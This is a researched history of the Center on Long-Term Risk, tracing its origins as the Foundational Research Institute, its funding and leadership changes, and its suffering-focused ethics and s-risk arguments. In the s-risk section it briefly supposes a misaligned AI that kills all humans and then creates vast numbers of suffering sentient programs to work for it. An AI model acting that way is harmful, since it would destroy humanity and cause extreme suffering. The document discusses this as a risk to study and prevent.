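# The Center on Long-Term Risk: its history from the Effective Altruism Foundation to 2026

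## What the Center on Long-Term Risk is and how its names fit together

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is a small London charity that researches the worst outcomes advanced artificial intelligence could cause and how to prevent them. Volunteers started it in July 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), and it took its present name in March 2020. Until the end of 2021 it ran as a project inside other organizations, mainly the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a Swiss charity. Since then it has been an independent charity under English law.

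The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) states in *About us* that its goal is to "address worst-case risks from the development and deployment of advanced AI". It currently focuses on harmful propensities in AI systems and failures of cooperation between such systems. Besides doing research, it makes and recommends grants and tries to build a community of people who share its priorities. CLR does this work because its main moral concern is reducing involuntary suffering in humans, other animals and any artificial minds that may one day exist. It holds that large amounts of happiness do not easily outweigh extreme suffering. It is also committed to cooperating with people who hold other values.

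The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has two streams of research, according to its *Summer Update 2026*. One is experimental work on AI personas, the characters or stable sets of traits that a language model takes on and carries into new situations. The other is theoretical work on safe Pareto improvements, changes in how agents bargain that leave every party at least as well off, however the bargaining would otherwise have gone. Eight research fellows joined for the summer of 2026, and CLR planned a four-week online course for August, partly to find recruits for the bargaining work. The Charity Commission's public register entry, *Center on Long-Term Risk*, records 17 employees and spending of £2.36 million in 2024.

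CLR's current mission statement omits the term "s-risk", which CLR used for years to describe its purpose. An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all suffering on Earth so far. In an older profile on a discussion forum, CLR still put the term at the center of its aims. The aim seems to have survived the rewording, since the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) gives reducing s-risks as the reason for all the work on AI. The charity's legal objects are even more general. They list education about emerging technologies and any other charitable purposes the trustees choose, without mentioning suffering.

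### Effective altruism, longtermism and transformative AI

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Before committing money or a career to a problem, its members compare problems by how much is at stake, how far extra effort would help, and how many people already work on them. The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) recalled in its plans for 2020 that it had run projects in global health, farm animal welfare, wild animal welfare and fundraising before it settled on AI. Among the movement's critics, Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruists are too close to the AI companies to restrain them, and that too many are willing to let AI systems inherit the future.

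Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is among the most important moral tasks today. The usual argument is that far more beings may live in the coming millennia than are alive now, so if their interests count equally, even a small change in how the future goes could matter more than most things one could do for people today. The argument also assumes that people today can tell which actions would make that future better. Doubts about this assumption led CLR's director to resign in 2025. Effective altruists don't have to accept longtermism, and many of the movement's donors give to health charities to help people alive now.

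Many longtermists worry most about existential risk, meaning human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's prospects. CLR belongs to a smaller group that worries most about a future containing enormous suffering. According to EAF, the two groups hardly worked together before 2018. CLR has still done research that both can use, including work on decision theory, forecasts of AI progress, malevolent individuals and extraterrestrial civilizations, which it listed in a fundraising appeal (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2023).

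Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. It need not be conscious or have a humanlike mind, and the change could come from one system or many. CLR's 2019 research agenda treats whether there will be one or many as an open question with large consequences, because several powerful systems with different goals could threaten or fight one another. For a longtermist with CLR's moral views, such systems are an obvious concern because they might determine who holds power, and on what terms, for a very long time.

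### The bodies behind the names

FRI was the name of a project, and at first CLR was too. The organizations that employed the staff and held the money had other names, and all of them have since closed or become inactive.

Two associations in Basel preceded the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF). GBS Switzerland was the local chapter of the German Giordano Bruno Foundation. Effective Altruism Switzerland worked alongside it because, according to EAF's transparency page, Effective Altruism Switzerland had obtained tax-deductible status somewhat earlier, so some large early donations went there and some employees had their contracts there. Both associations funded the same projects. In November 2015 GBS Switzerland transferred all its activities and funds to EAF, and on 15 December 2015 Effective Altruism Switzerland dissolved.

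"Effective Altruism Foundation" is the most confusing of the names, because three legal bodies have used it:

- The Swiss body, *Stiftung für Effektiven Altruismus* in Basel, is a foundation in the strict sense. Its charter is much broader than CLR's mission and covers poverty, animal suffering, international cooperation and future technologies.
- The German body bore the same German name but was a registered association in Berlin, although *Stiftung* means "foundation".
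- The third is CLR's own charity. The Charity Commission registered it on 7 July 2021 and lists "Effective Altruism Foundation" among its previous names.

When the Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) announced its new name, it said it would drop EAF as a brand but keep it for the legal entities to save effort, which helps explain the English case.

EAF was also an umbrella for several projects. Its *Our plans for 2017* has separate chapters for FRI, outreach, the animal advocacy group Sentience Politics, and Raising for Effective Giving, which collected donations from professional poker players. EAF calls FRI its research project in its own version of the renaming notice, *EAF/FRI are now the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)* (2020).

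CLR's operations moved to the English charity at the end of 2021, but EAF continued to collect donations on CLR's behalf, according to an earlier version of CLR's *Transparency* page. Supporting CLR was EAF's largest program in 2022. The Swiss foundation has been in formal liquidation since 16 December 2024, according to EAF's legal notice. EAF's German association was no longer active as of 2025. In a closing message, EAF directs its supporters to CLR, which it regards as carrying on a similar mission.

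FRI dates from July 2013, more than two years before EAF took over its predecessors' work. CLR's description of itself as having begun as "a project of EAF" is therefore shorthand for a project of the organizations that became EAF. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page, volunteers did all the work in 2013 and there were no expenses, spending in 2014 was $28,422, and the two Basel associations ran the project in 2015. EAF's financial figures for 2015 are consistent with this. Of the 72,261 Swiss francs that went to FRI that year, GBS Switzerland paid 64,039, Effective Altruism Switzerland paid 8,222, and the new foundation paid nothing.

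A little outside evidence supports the founding date of July 2013. Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, which the independent researcher Issa Rice began, records that Brian Tomasik, an essayist on reducing suffering, opened a Facebook poll on 11 July 2013 to name a new organization for research on future suffering, and that FRI's web address was registered on 30 August. The timeline takes the founding date itself from FRI's own website, so that entry is not independent evidence.

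### The history in dates

The table shows the project's changes of name and legal home. The early columns on leadership and focus are based on the Effective Altruism Foundation's plans for 2018, Torges and Vollmer's *Our plans for 2019*, and the plans for 2020. The information on the 2025 change of directors comes from Clifton's *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* (2025) and that year's annual review.

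| Period | Name | Legal home | City | Leader | Stated focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2013 to Nov. 2015 | FRI | Volunteers in 2013; later GBS Switzerland and Effective Altruism Switzerland | Basel (seat of both associations) | Jonas Vollmer among the co-founders | Research on future suffering |
| Nov. 2015 to 2017 | FRI | EAF | Basel, then Berlin | New EAF management from the end of 2016 | How best to reduce suffering in the long-term future |
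| 2018 to March 2020 | FRI | EAF | Berlin; London from 2019 | Jonas Vollmer, joined in 2018 by Stefan Torges as Co-Executive Director of EAF | S-risks from advanced AI |
| March 2020 to end of 2021 | CLR | EAF | London | Jesse Clifton as Research Director | Cooperation and conflict involving transformative AI |
| 2022 to Jan. 2025 | CLR | Independent English charity | London | Jesse Clifton, latterly as Executive Director | Reducing s-risks, mainly from AI conflict |
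| Jan. 2025 to Dec. 2026 | CLR | Independent English charity | London | Tristan Cook as Managing Director; Mia Taylor as Research Director until Aug. 2025 | AI personas and safe Pareto improvements |

The last column is simplified, since FRI's researchers were already writing about AI and decision theory in 2017, and CLR's plan for 2021 named malevolence as a second focus area. The opening of that plan still appears below the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2025* (2025). The city column lists the working office. The Swiss foundation kept its legal seat in Basel throughout, while its staff worked in Berlin and then in London.

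### Organizations with similar names

The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main coordinating bodies, is a different organization from the Effective Altruism Foundation. According to *CEA’s 2017 review and 2018 plans*, it had its own president, the philosopher William MacAskill, and a staff of 21 at the end of 2017. EAF did pass part of its German-speaking community work to the Centre. EAF's Berlin association is also separate from Effective Altruism Germany, which coordinates the movement's local community in Germany and is still active.

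CLR's present name is easily confused with that of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, usually abbreviated CLTR. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* describes CLTR as an independent British think tank that advises governments on extreme risks, above all from AI and biology. Both organizations deal with AI and work in Britain, but CLTR gives policy advice on a range of disasters, while CLR mostly does research that starts from a moral concern with suffering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a large review of the evidence on AI risks, lists CLTR, not CLR, among its civil-society reviewers.

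### What kinds of source exist

Most of the record comes from the organization itself, which published plans and reviews nearly every year, first as the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) and later as CLR. These documents are unusually frank about failure. EAF's *Annual Review 2017* says that EAF had grown too fast without adequate long-term planning, and a year later Torges and Vollmer wrote that they had changed strategy too slowly. These admissions are fairly safe to believe, since EAF had little to gain by inventing them. Claims of success need more care. For instance, EAF reported that participants in a 2019 workshop rated it about four times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done, but the organizers collected those ratings themselves.

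Accounts and public registers are a firmer check on money, dates and legal form. Auditors examined the Swiss bodies' books, and the English charity files its accounts with the Charity Commission. Readers can use these documents to correct loose statements. For example, CLR writes that EAF ceased operations in 2025, but the liquidation formally began in December 2024. The documents can't be used to judge the quality of the research, and the registers depend on what charities submit. The Commission's entry lists five trustees, including Jonas Vollmer, whereas CLR's *Team* page lists six and has Vollmer as an advisor. The most likely explanation is that the board changed between the two dates.

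The other large source is the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's online discussion board. Clifton explained his resignation there in more personal terms than an annual review would allow, and readers questioned him about it. Many of the people who comment on CLR's posts know its staff or share its aims, though critics have posted there too. In July 2017, Mike Johnson argued there that FRI's theory of consciousness was mistaken and that it should therefore rethink its approach.

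## A research project inside a Swiss effective altruism charity, 2013 to 2017

### From a humanist chapter to an effective altruism foundation

GBS Switzerland's German parent, the Giordano Bruno Stiftung, is an organization for secular humanists. According to the foundation's *Think Tank for Humanism and Enlightenment*, it promotes a rational, evidence-based alternative to the traditional religions and has more than 10,000 supporting members and 50 regional and university groups. People who want ethics to rest on reason and evidence were likely to take an interest in effective altruism, which applies both to giving, though nothing in the foundation's program obliges anyone to compare charities by how much good they do per franc. The foundation had also awarded its prize to Peter Singer, whose arguments about poverty and animals inspired many effective altruists, and it had its own campaign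 for the basic rights of great apes.

Effective altruism had reached Swiss universities by 2012, when the psychologist Lucius Caviola introduced it at the University of St. Gallen in a talk on choosing a career for its effect on the world. Holly Morgan, who had helped start the movement in Oxford, later spent a weekend with around 30 people at a Swiss ski resort and described the group in *Effective Altruism Camp in Switzerland*, published by The Life You Can Save. Her post is undated, but she listed FRI among the things the Swiss had founded and wrote that the term "effective altruism" was less than two years old, so the camp probably took place in the autumn of 2013.

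Morgan listed the organizations the Swiss had created, including GBS Switzerland, a freethinkers' group at the University of Basel, a Swiss branch of the giving pledge Giving What We Can, three chapters of a student network called THINK, FRI, and Effective Altruism Switzerland, which the group had set up that summer to connect the others. The gathering was small, so the same few people must have run several of these. Morgan thought their biggest success was a brief ban on meat in their university's cafeteria, which brought them 150 newspaper articles and a talk show appearance. She also noticed that effective altruists in Switzerland and Sweden cared more about animals than those in English-speaking countries did.

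In 2014 the local groups in Basel, Bern and St. Gallen held a total of 40 talks and meetups, by the Effective Altruism Foundation's count, and the Basel office ran two three-day camps and published about 70 blog posts. Donors could also get a tax deduction by giving money to GBS Switzerland and naming the foreign charity they wanted the association to pass it on to. By May 2015 the association was also recruiting in Germany. The notice for Your Siblings' *Effective Altruism Berlin Meetup #3* (2015) advertises a talk by "the Swiss GBS" at the city's Humboldt University.

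The Giordano Bruno Stiftung, a German humanist foundation, and its Swiss chapter began their effective altruism project together, according to the foundation's page *Effective Altruism*. EAF took over from the chapter, GBS Switzerland, in November 2015. The German foundation stayed involved until the end of 2017, according to the German version of the page, *Effektiver Altruismus*. It decided to spend any later donations for the project on the campaign for great apes.

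The philosopher Adriano Mannino was the most prominent of the people who built the charity and its research project. In a farewell notice, the Effective Altruism Foundation called him a co-founder and, presumably with some generosity, the main creative mind behind many of its activities. The student journalist Kevin Kohler introduced him as EAF's president in a report on a panel about universal basic income, where Mannino argued for trying the idea gradually. The biography in the Parmenides Foundation's *Adriano Mannino* credits him with co-founding and leading three non-profits, in human rights, animal rights and AI safety. It doesn't name them, though FRI would fit the last description.

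Jonas Vollmer co-founded FRI, but the early roles of Mannino's other colleagues are harder to establish. Lukas Gloor and David Althaus published FRI's paper on risks of astronomical suffering in September 2016, and Gloor wrote about the ethics of suffering the following year. Tobias Pulver sat with Vollmer on the board of the group's animal campaign. Gloor, Althaus and Pulver may well have belonged to the group from the start, but these documents don't show it.

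### The founding of FRI

Brian Tomasik, who asked for a name for the new institute in a Facebook poll in July 2013, was not Swiss and had no background in the humanist movement. He had studied computer science, mathematics, statistics and economics at Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania. He had been publishing essays on his own website since 2006, at first under the heading of utilitarianism and from 2008 under the heading of reducing suffering. According to Timelines, he left his job at Microsoft in October 2013 to focus on research, three months after FRI began.

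The poll suggests that the institute was Tomasik's plan as much as anyone's, while Morgan counted it among the Swiss community's creations. The two accounts are compatible, since Tomasik brought a body of writing and a research program, and the Swiss had an association that could receive donations and employ people. *Brian Tomasik*, a profile on GBS Schweiz's website, calls him both the director of FRI and "our researcher". It describes his subject as steering new technologies, particularly AI, onto ethically safer paths. The profile appears above a post from February 2015, so FRI was probably working on AI well before EAF existed.

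CLR says volunteers did all of FRI's work in 2013, and the group's accounts for that year are consistent with this. According to the Effective Altruism Foundation, about 70% of spending went to other organizations as grants and about 25% to the animal campaign, leaving about 5% for everything else. Individual donors provided 93% of the income, and membership fees provided the rest.

FRI's website was online by April 2014. The first expenses that the Center on Long-Term Risk records for the institute are from that year and total $28,422. This was less than one ordinary Swiss salary, although the group didn't pay ordinary salaries. *ANBI Information*, the Effective Altruism Foundation's notice for Dutch donors, said that staff should earn enough to live on and that large differences in pay should be avoided.

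The Basel accounts list slightly more for research in 2014, at 29,204 Swiss francs (roughly $32,000 at that year's exchange rate). Their research heading also covered *Crucial Considerations*, a research blog that GBS Switzerland ran alongside FRI's website, which may explain the difference.

On 1 July 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, announced its first round of AI safety grants, and Kaj Sotala of FRI was among the recipients. Timelines lists 1 September as the payment date. The award is one of the few early signs that people with no stake in FRI thought its staff could do useful research. It is stronger evidence about Sotala than about FRI's general approach, since funders of this kind judge a particular proposal.

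The grant probably added little to the budget. The Effective Altruism Foundation wrote in its notice for Dutch donors that most of its funding came from individuals who had pledged a percentage of their income, and that it received no significant contributions from institutions. Later, in 2017, Sotala published an article in the physics journal *Physica Scripta* on how quickly artificial superintelligence could develop.

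### Animal politics, poker and money for other charities

FRI was a minor project within the charity. Its biggest sister project at first was Sentience Politics, which used Swiss direct democracy on behalf of animals. Swiss citizens can force a local, cantonal or national vote on a proposal by collecting enough signatures. In its first three years, Sentience Politics launched five such initiatives and two other campaigns. In 2016 it filed one proposal to give primates basic rights in Basel and another to require plant-based meals in Lucerne's public canteens.

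The project's starting date is uncertain. The Effective Altruism Foundation wrote in its review of 2017 that it launched Sentience Politics in 2014, but in its accounts, a quarter of the group's 2013 spending went to a project of that name. Either the campaign existed in some form before its official launch, or the accountants later put older animal work under the new name.

GBS Switzerland and a group of poker players, including Liv Boeree and Igor Kurganov, founded the fundraiser Raising for Effective Giving (REG) and launched it in July 2014 at the World Series of Poker in Las Vegas. About 50 professional players joined within months. The Giordano Bruno Stiftung said REG focused on poker players because of how they think. A good player makes the bet with the highest expected value, even though it will often lose, and effective altruists recommend choosing charities in a similar way.

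REG was cheap to run, costing 75,166 francs in 2015. The *EA Newsletter* (2017) reported under REG's name that a matching drive by the players Dan Smith and Martin Crowley had raised $1.7 million, most of it for charities recommended by the American evaluator GiveWell. EAF described its part as supporting Smith's drive, so it would be wrong to credit REG with the whole amount.

Outreach was the general work of building the movement through lectures, conferences, local groups, advice on careers and donations, and contact with journalists. A conference in Berlin in October 2016 drew more than 250 people. As part of its political outreach, EAF filed an initiative to make the city of Zurich give 1% of its budget to effective charities, which could have raised about $90 million a year.

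Most of the money that came to Basel went to other charities rather than to these projects. Such grants made up 62% of the total in 2014 and 65% in 2015. Donors chose the recipients, and the board says it was able to follow all their wishes in 2014. EAF continued this service. Of the $586,400 it raised for other charities in the first nine months of 2016, about 70% was for work on global poverty and 14% for AI safety, according to its plans for 2017. The size of the grants therefore shows the donors' priorities, and the grants are better left out when assessing the organization's own.

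### FRI's growing share of the money

The table gives the amounts for the group's own projects in Swiss francs, from the Effective Altruism Foundation's published figures. The charity may use an unrestricted donation as it likes, but it must spend a restricted donation on the project the donor chose.

| Project | 2014: donations allotted | 2015: expenses | 2016: unrestricted donations allotted | 2016: restricted donations |
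|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRI (in 2014, all research) | 29,204 | 72,261 | 438,622 | 52,394 |
| Sentience Politics | 112,524 | 112,431 | 90,630 | 134,687 |
| REG | 47,812 | 75,166 | 69,073 | 134,621 |
| Outreach (in 2014, movement building and operations) | 110,894 | 131,413 | 279,592 | 50,672 |
| All own projects | 300,434 | 391,271 | 877,918 | 372,375 |
| FRI's share | 10% | 18% | 50% | 14% |

FRI's share rose from about 10% in 2014 to about 18% in 2015, and in 2016 the board gave FRI half of the unrestricted donations. Outreach kept about a third throughout. Sentience Politics' share fell the most, from more than a third of the project money in 2014 to a tenth of the unrestricted donations in 2016.

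Only the 2015 figures are expenses. The other columns show how the charity divided donations, and a project may save part of what it receives. EAF was certainly trying to save, since its fundraising goals for 2017 included enough to cover a further twelve months. The increase from 72,261 to 438,622 francs therefore exaggerates how fast FRI's work grew. It is still good evidence of what the leadership wanted, because nobody had told the board where this money should go.

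Donors who named a project mostly chose ones other than FRI. It got 14% of the restricted donations in 2016, hardly more than outreach, while REG and Sentience Politics each got more than a third. EAF said it divided the unrestricted money according to the donors' interests, the board's view of each project's effectiveness, and how much more money each could use. Some donors may have told the board privately that they favored research. Even so, the contrast suggests that FRI rose mainly because the people in charge believed in it, and less because it was popular with supporters.

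FRI's own accounts for 2016 broadly confirm the amount. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Annual Financial Statement 2016* for the institute shows 565,148 francs in donations, none of them restricted. The transparency page's figures for FRI add up to 566,579 francs, including 75,563 francs that the page classes as other income rather than donations.

### Mannino's resignation and the reorganization of 2017

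In 2016, EAF opened a headquarters in Berlin, doubled its staff from about 12.5 full-time posts to 25, and began work on three more continents. It then announced that its board had accepted Mannino's resignation "as its president and member" the week before. The board cited strategic differences between Mannino and the management, his plans to concentrate on research and writing, and the need to avoid conflicts of interest with new projects he wanted to co-found. It added that both sides still shared the goal of reducing the suffering of all sentient beings and would pursue it better separately.

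The announcement is undated. The *EA Newsletter* reported the resignation on 5 January 2017, and EAF's review of that year puts a change of executive management at the end of 2016. The board therefore most likely accepted the resignation in December 2016.

The board didn't explain what the strategic differences were, but the new management's decisions offer some hints. In its plans for 2017, the Effective Altruism Foundation admitted that it had spread its resources over too many activities and had not properly explained some strategic choices, such as the rapid expansion of Sentience Politics abroad. Early in 2017 it abandoned that expansion. It also loosened central control over the projects, which in its view made them quicker to act. Mannino may have favored the faster, more centralized approach, but this is a guess, and the board's other two reasons would have been enough for a philosopher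 who wanted to write and start something new. FRI's share of spending was already rising in 2015, so the turn toward research had begun before he left.

The new management said that most unrestricted money in 2017 would probably go to outreach and FRI, so donors who wanted to help Sentience Politics would have to say so. In June 2017 EAF announced that it would divide the animal project in two. According to the Effective Altruism Foundation's *Update on the future of Sentience Politics*, the Swiss campaign became an independent organization under Meret Schneider and Sophie Kwass and would prioritize a planned national vote on banning factory farming. Kelly Witwicki and Jacy Reese took the research on animal advocacy into the new Sentience Institute, which EAF helped start with $60,000. EAF kept a small project on wild animal suffering.

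The separation was friendly but slow. Vollmer and Pulver stayed on the campaign's board, and EAF kept helping with its administration. EAF admitted in its annual review that both sides had gone through long periods of uncertainty and that the talks had been needlessly strenuous. In November 2017 the campaign won its first major vote, when 60% of voters in Zurich supported making the city promote environmentally friendly food.

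EAF had hoped to repeat REG's success with poker players in other professions, especially among financial traders, but concluded in 2017 that the model didn't transfer well. It kept REG in-house as part of a wider fundraising project that also advised major donors and passed on tax-deductible gifts. The rest of EAF's outreach became a separate community project, which EAF gave up over the next two years.

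By the end of 2017, EAF's staff had shrunk to 18.5 full-time posts, and half of the drop was due to the departure of Sentience Politics. EAF now called itself a "project incubator" rather than a think tank, meaning that it started projects and ran them until they could operate independently. FRI was to remain part of EAF, which planned 14 to 19 posts for 2018, including five to nine for FRI and three or four for fundraising.

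## From reducing suffering to preventing s-risks

FRI's research began with the moral view, shared by Tomasik and the Swiss founders, that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. By 2017 its researchers had combined this view with several claims about the far future and concluded that suffering on an astronomical scale was the most important thing to prevent. A person can accept either the moral view or the claims about the future without accepting the other.

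### Suffering-focused ethics

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016), Lukas Gloor described suffering-focused ethics as a family of moral views that treat preventing suffering as the most important moral aim, or at least an especially important one. Most people who hold such a view also care about other things. Gloor presented four intuitions and argued that each could support giving priority to suffering, even for a reader who rejected the other three.

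One intuition many people seem to have is that possible suffering matters as much as actual suffering, but possible happiness matters less than actual happiness. If they could either create a million happy beings on an empty planet or rescue a thousand miserable ones on another, they would rescue the thousand first, even though they would think it terrible to create a million miserable beings.

Another intuition is that nothing can make up for the worst suffering. Gloor asks whether readers would choose a week of the worst possible torture followed by forty years of bliss rather than a painless death. Some would, but he doubts that it would be right for them to make the same trade for others. A swimmer may gladly cross hot sand to reach the sea. It is much less obvious that anyone should program a computer to create some minds that feel only the hot sand and many others that feel only the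 swim, since the minds in pain would get nothing in return.

Gloor's other two intuitions are that happiness may simply be the absence of suffering, and that other values have diminishing returns. Most people would probably prefer ten billion perfectly happy people to a civilization a billion times larger whose members suffer a good deal but still have lives worth living, but few would think that one more tortured person matters less because many others are already being tortured.

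The force of these examples depends on how readers react to them, and Gloor cites no survey of how people respond. He acknowledges in his notes that some philosophers reject the asymmetry between happiness and suffering, and that the asymmetry leads to puzzles. For example, if creating a happy child is morally neutral, it seems to make no difference whether the child will be very happy or only fairly happy.

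Negative utilitarianism is the strongest member of the family. A classical utilitarian judges an act by the happiness it produces minus the suffering. A strict negative utilitarian counts only the suffering, so no amount of happiness can justify any pain. Some versions apply this rule only to suffering above a threshold, such as torture. Weak negative utilitarianism always counts happiness but gives suffering more weight. The philosopher Simon Knutsson pointed out in June 2016 that "more weight" is harder to define than it looks. A person could count each unit of suffering double if happiness and suffering came in units on one scale, but whether happiness and suffering do is very controversial.

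A common objection to negative utilitarianism, raised by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, is that its supporters ought to welcome the painless destruction of the world, since nobody would be left to suffer. Knutsson (2016) replied in *Thoughts on Ord's "Why I'm not a negative utilitarian"* that the argument works equally well against traditional utilitarianism, which would presumably require killing everyone if happier beings could take their place. But showing that both views face the problem doesn't make the conclusion any easier to accept. Pluralists have a better answer, because they combine the duty to reduce suffering with other duties. *Short Review on Part I*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the academics Clark Wolf and Jamie Mayerfeld, who include duties not to kill and to respect people's autonomy. FRI was pluralist in this sense, and Gloor's essay calls for non-violent,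 cooperative activism.

### Tranquilism

*Tranquilism* (Gloor, 2017) turned the idea that happiness is the absence of suffering into a theory of well-being. According to this theory, a moment of experience is as good as it can be for someone if and only if she has no craving to change it. A craving is a conscious need for the present experience to be different, such as wanting a headache to stop or longing for a cigarette.

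The rival theory, hedonism, ranks experiences on a scale from bad through neutral to good, so intense pleasure is better than calm contentment. The tranquilist scale has no positive half, so contentment and ecstasy are both at the top, and everything else is worse the more craving it contains. Gloor imagines someone half asleep in a warm bed who learns that the greatest pleasure of her life is a minute's walk away in the cold, though she will remember none of it the next day. A hedonist has to think she is missing something if she stays in bed, while a tranquilist thinks she is fine where she is.

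Gloor's theory also implies that pain isn't bad for people who aren't bothered by it. People with a condition called pain asymbolia report feeling pain in this way.

The obvious counterexamples to tranquilism are the high points of life, such as holding one's newborn child. Gloor replies that these moments matter to people because of their goals and life stories, and that the theory covers only the value of experiences in themselves. The reply is fair, but it makes tranquilism hard to test, since a defender can always attribute the value of a great pleasure to the goals behind it.

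Gloor accepts that, by this measure, an empty world is in a sense better than one with many happy beings and a few suffering ones. He avoids Ord's objection only by adding other considerations, including the goals of existing people and the need to cooperate with them. Tranquilism was therefore never meant as a complete moral theory, and FRI didn't require anyone to accept it.

Gloor recalls in the paper that he and Adriano Mannino developed some of these ideas in long discussions between 2011 and 2014, so at least these two were working together before FRI existed. He also thanks Tobias Pulver and David Althaus for feedback over the years.

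### The range of FRI's early research

Much of FRI's early research grew out of Tomasik's essays. In *Risks of astronomical future suffering*, Tomasik (2011) argued that colonizing space would probably increase total suffering. He recommended making a spacefaring future better if it happens, rather than trying to stop it, because many others care about humanity's spread into the cosmos. FRI's later references date the essay to 2013, so Tomasik probably wrote it for his own website and FRI adopted it.

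Wild animals were one of FRI's subjects. Many species produce far more young than can survive, so a large share of animals may die painfully soon after birth. FRI saw this as both a problem in its own right and a precedent. Althaus and Gloor argued in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) that evolution, a process not guided by concern for welfare, had already produced vast misery, and that a powerful AI might do the same.

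Another subject was digital minds. Johnson's *Why I think the Foundational Research Institute should rethink its approach* noted in July 2017 that FRI wanted to discuss suffering in AI systems, simulated brains and even video game characters. Tomasik had written a paper in 2014 on reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn from numerical rewards. In the comments on Johnson's post, he explained why it is hard to tell whether such a program is suffering. Adding the same number to all its rewards leaves its behavior unchanged, so an agent with rewards from 1 to 10 acts like one with rewards from −10 to −1. Similarly, an agent's choice to stay in a room doesn't show whether it is staying for a party or because the street is even colder than the room.

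These questions led to the philosophy of consciousness. According to Timelines, Luke Muehlhauser of the Open Philanthropy Project, a large American grantmaker, interviewed Tomasik in October 2016 for an investigation into which beings deserve moral concern. Tomasik even cared a little about possible suffering in fundamental physics.

FRI also studied cooperation between people with different values. A group that wants to reduce suffering can gain from compromise with people who want a large and flourishing civilization, because both lose if they spend their effort fighting each other. In an August 2017 paper on decision theory, Caspar Oesterheld extended the idea to agents too far away to communicate. FRI's handful of staff covered a wide range of topics, which fit together if the aim is to find out which beings can suffer and who will determine how many of them there are.

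FRI's researchers did not all agree about ethics. Kaj Sotala commented on Johnson's post that he would much prefer a universe full of blissful minds to a barren one, but wanted to help those in extreme suffering first. Tomasik wrote that extreme suffering felt so severe to him that nothing else compared in importance. According to another team member, FRI had considered rough agreement on values almost necessary for staff until 2016, then relaxed the requirement for people who were otherwise a good fit.

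### What counts as an s-risk

Max Daniel, then FRI's executive director, gave the talk *S-risks* at an effective altruism conference in Boston in 2017. He defined an s-risk as a risk of "severe suffering on a cosmic scale" that would vastly exceed all suffering on Earth so far. He started from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's way of sorting risks by scope (how many individuals a risk affects) and severity (how bad the outcome is for each). A fatal car crash is severe but small in scope. Daniel considered factory farming worse than death for many of its victims, and said an s-risk would be about as severe but larger in scope.

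FRI's pages now define s-risks slightly differently, probably since staff revised the pages in 2019. They describe an s-risk as a risk of events that cause suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means large compared with the suffering expected in the future anyway. The older definition compares an outcome with Earth's past, whereas the newer one compares it with the part of future suffering that people can influence. The newer comparison is more useful for choosing what to work on but much harder to estimate.

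A pandemic that quickly killed everyone would be an extinction risk but not an s-risk. A misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with human interests, could be both, since it might kill all humans and then build enormous numbers of sentient programs that suffer while they work for it. Althaus and Gloor's example of a future with 10³⁵ happy individuals and 10²⁵ unhappy ones isn't an existential catastrophe in any ordinary sense, because humanity has survived and mostly flourished, with ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one. It is still an s-risk, because the unhappy beings would outnumber all humans who have ever lived by about a hundred trillion to one.

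The distinction matters because work on one risk can make the other worse. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, gives this as a reason to consider the two together. If humanity survives, it may spread through space, and the suffering may spread with it. Suppose the expected future contains an amount of happiness H and an amount of suffering S, and a person thinks it takes r units of happiness to make up for one unit of suffering. Survival is good in expectation, by that person's values, only if

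H − rS > 0, or equivalently H/S > r.

Althaus and Gloor call the amount of happiness a person thinks is needed to outweigh one unit of suffering that person's "normative exchange rate". If the future contains a hundred times as much happiness as suffering, humanity's survival looks good to someone whose rate is 10 and bad to someone whose rate is 1,000. Althaus and Gloor conclude that people with a high rate should work on improving the future rather than on preventing extinction, and should cooperate with those who try to prevent it.

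### The argument for working on s-risks

Daniel defined s-risks as the worst risks in scope and severity, but he warned his audience that this alone does not make preventing them the best thing anyone can do. A terrible outcome may be too unlikely, or too hard to influence, to deserve much effort. The argument for prioritizing s-risks therefore needs several further premises.

Daniel's argument depends on the future being potentially vast. He expected people to find this absurd, since nobody could yet send humans to Mars. He answered that people judge probability by how easily they can recall an example, so they underestimate the probability of unprecedented events. He also pointed to two technologies that people already expected for other reasons. Superintelligent AI could make space colonization feasible, and artificial sentience (machines that can feel) could allow minds to be created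 in enormous numbers. He noted that most current philosophical theories of mind allow for artificial sentience in principle. That is enough to answer the charge of absurdity, but it gives little indication of how likely sentient machines are.

Daniel also denied that he was making a version of Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of hell outweighs everything else. He argued that s-risks deserve attention because science and general knowledge suggest that their probability isn't negligible. He thought they were not much less likely than extinction from AI, and that anyone who worried about extinction but not s-risks had the burden of proof. This goes too far, because the s-risks he had in mind mostly require both powerful AI and sentient machines, while extinction from AI requires only powerful AI. That is good reason to think those s-risks less likely. How much less depends on the chance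 that the machines would be sentient and would suffer.

Suffering must also grow with the size of the future. Optimists reply that nearly everyone prefers happiness to suffering and that technology has made human lives better. Some prominent effective altruists privately estimated that the future would contain a million times as much happiness as suffering. Althaus and Gloor agreed that happiness would probably predominate in expectation, but thought this estimate was overconfident. As a counterexample, they cited factory farming, which technology made possible and people with ordinary values tolerate. They added that most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely but extremely good futures, so a typical future could be much worse than the average.

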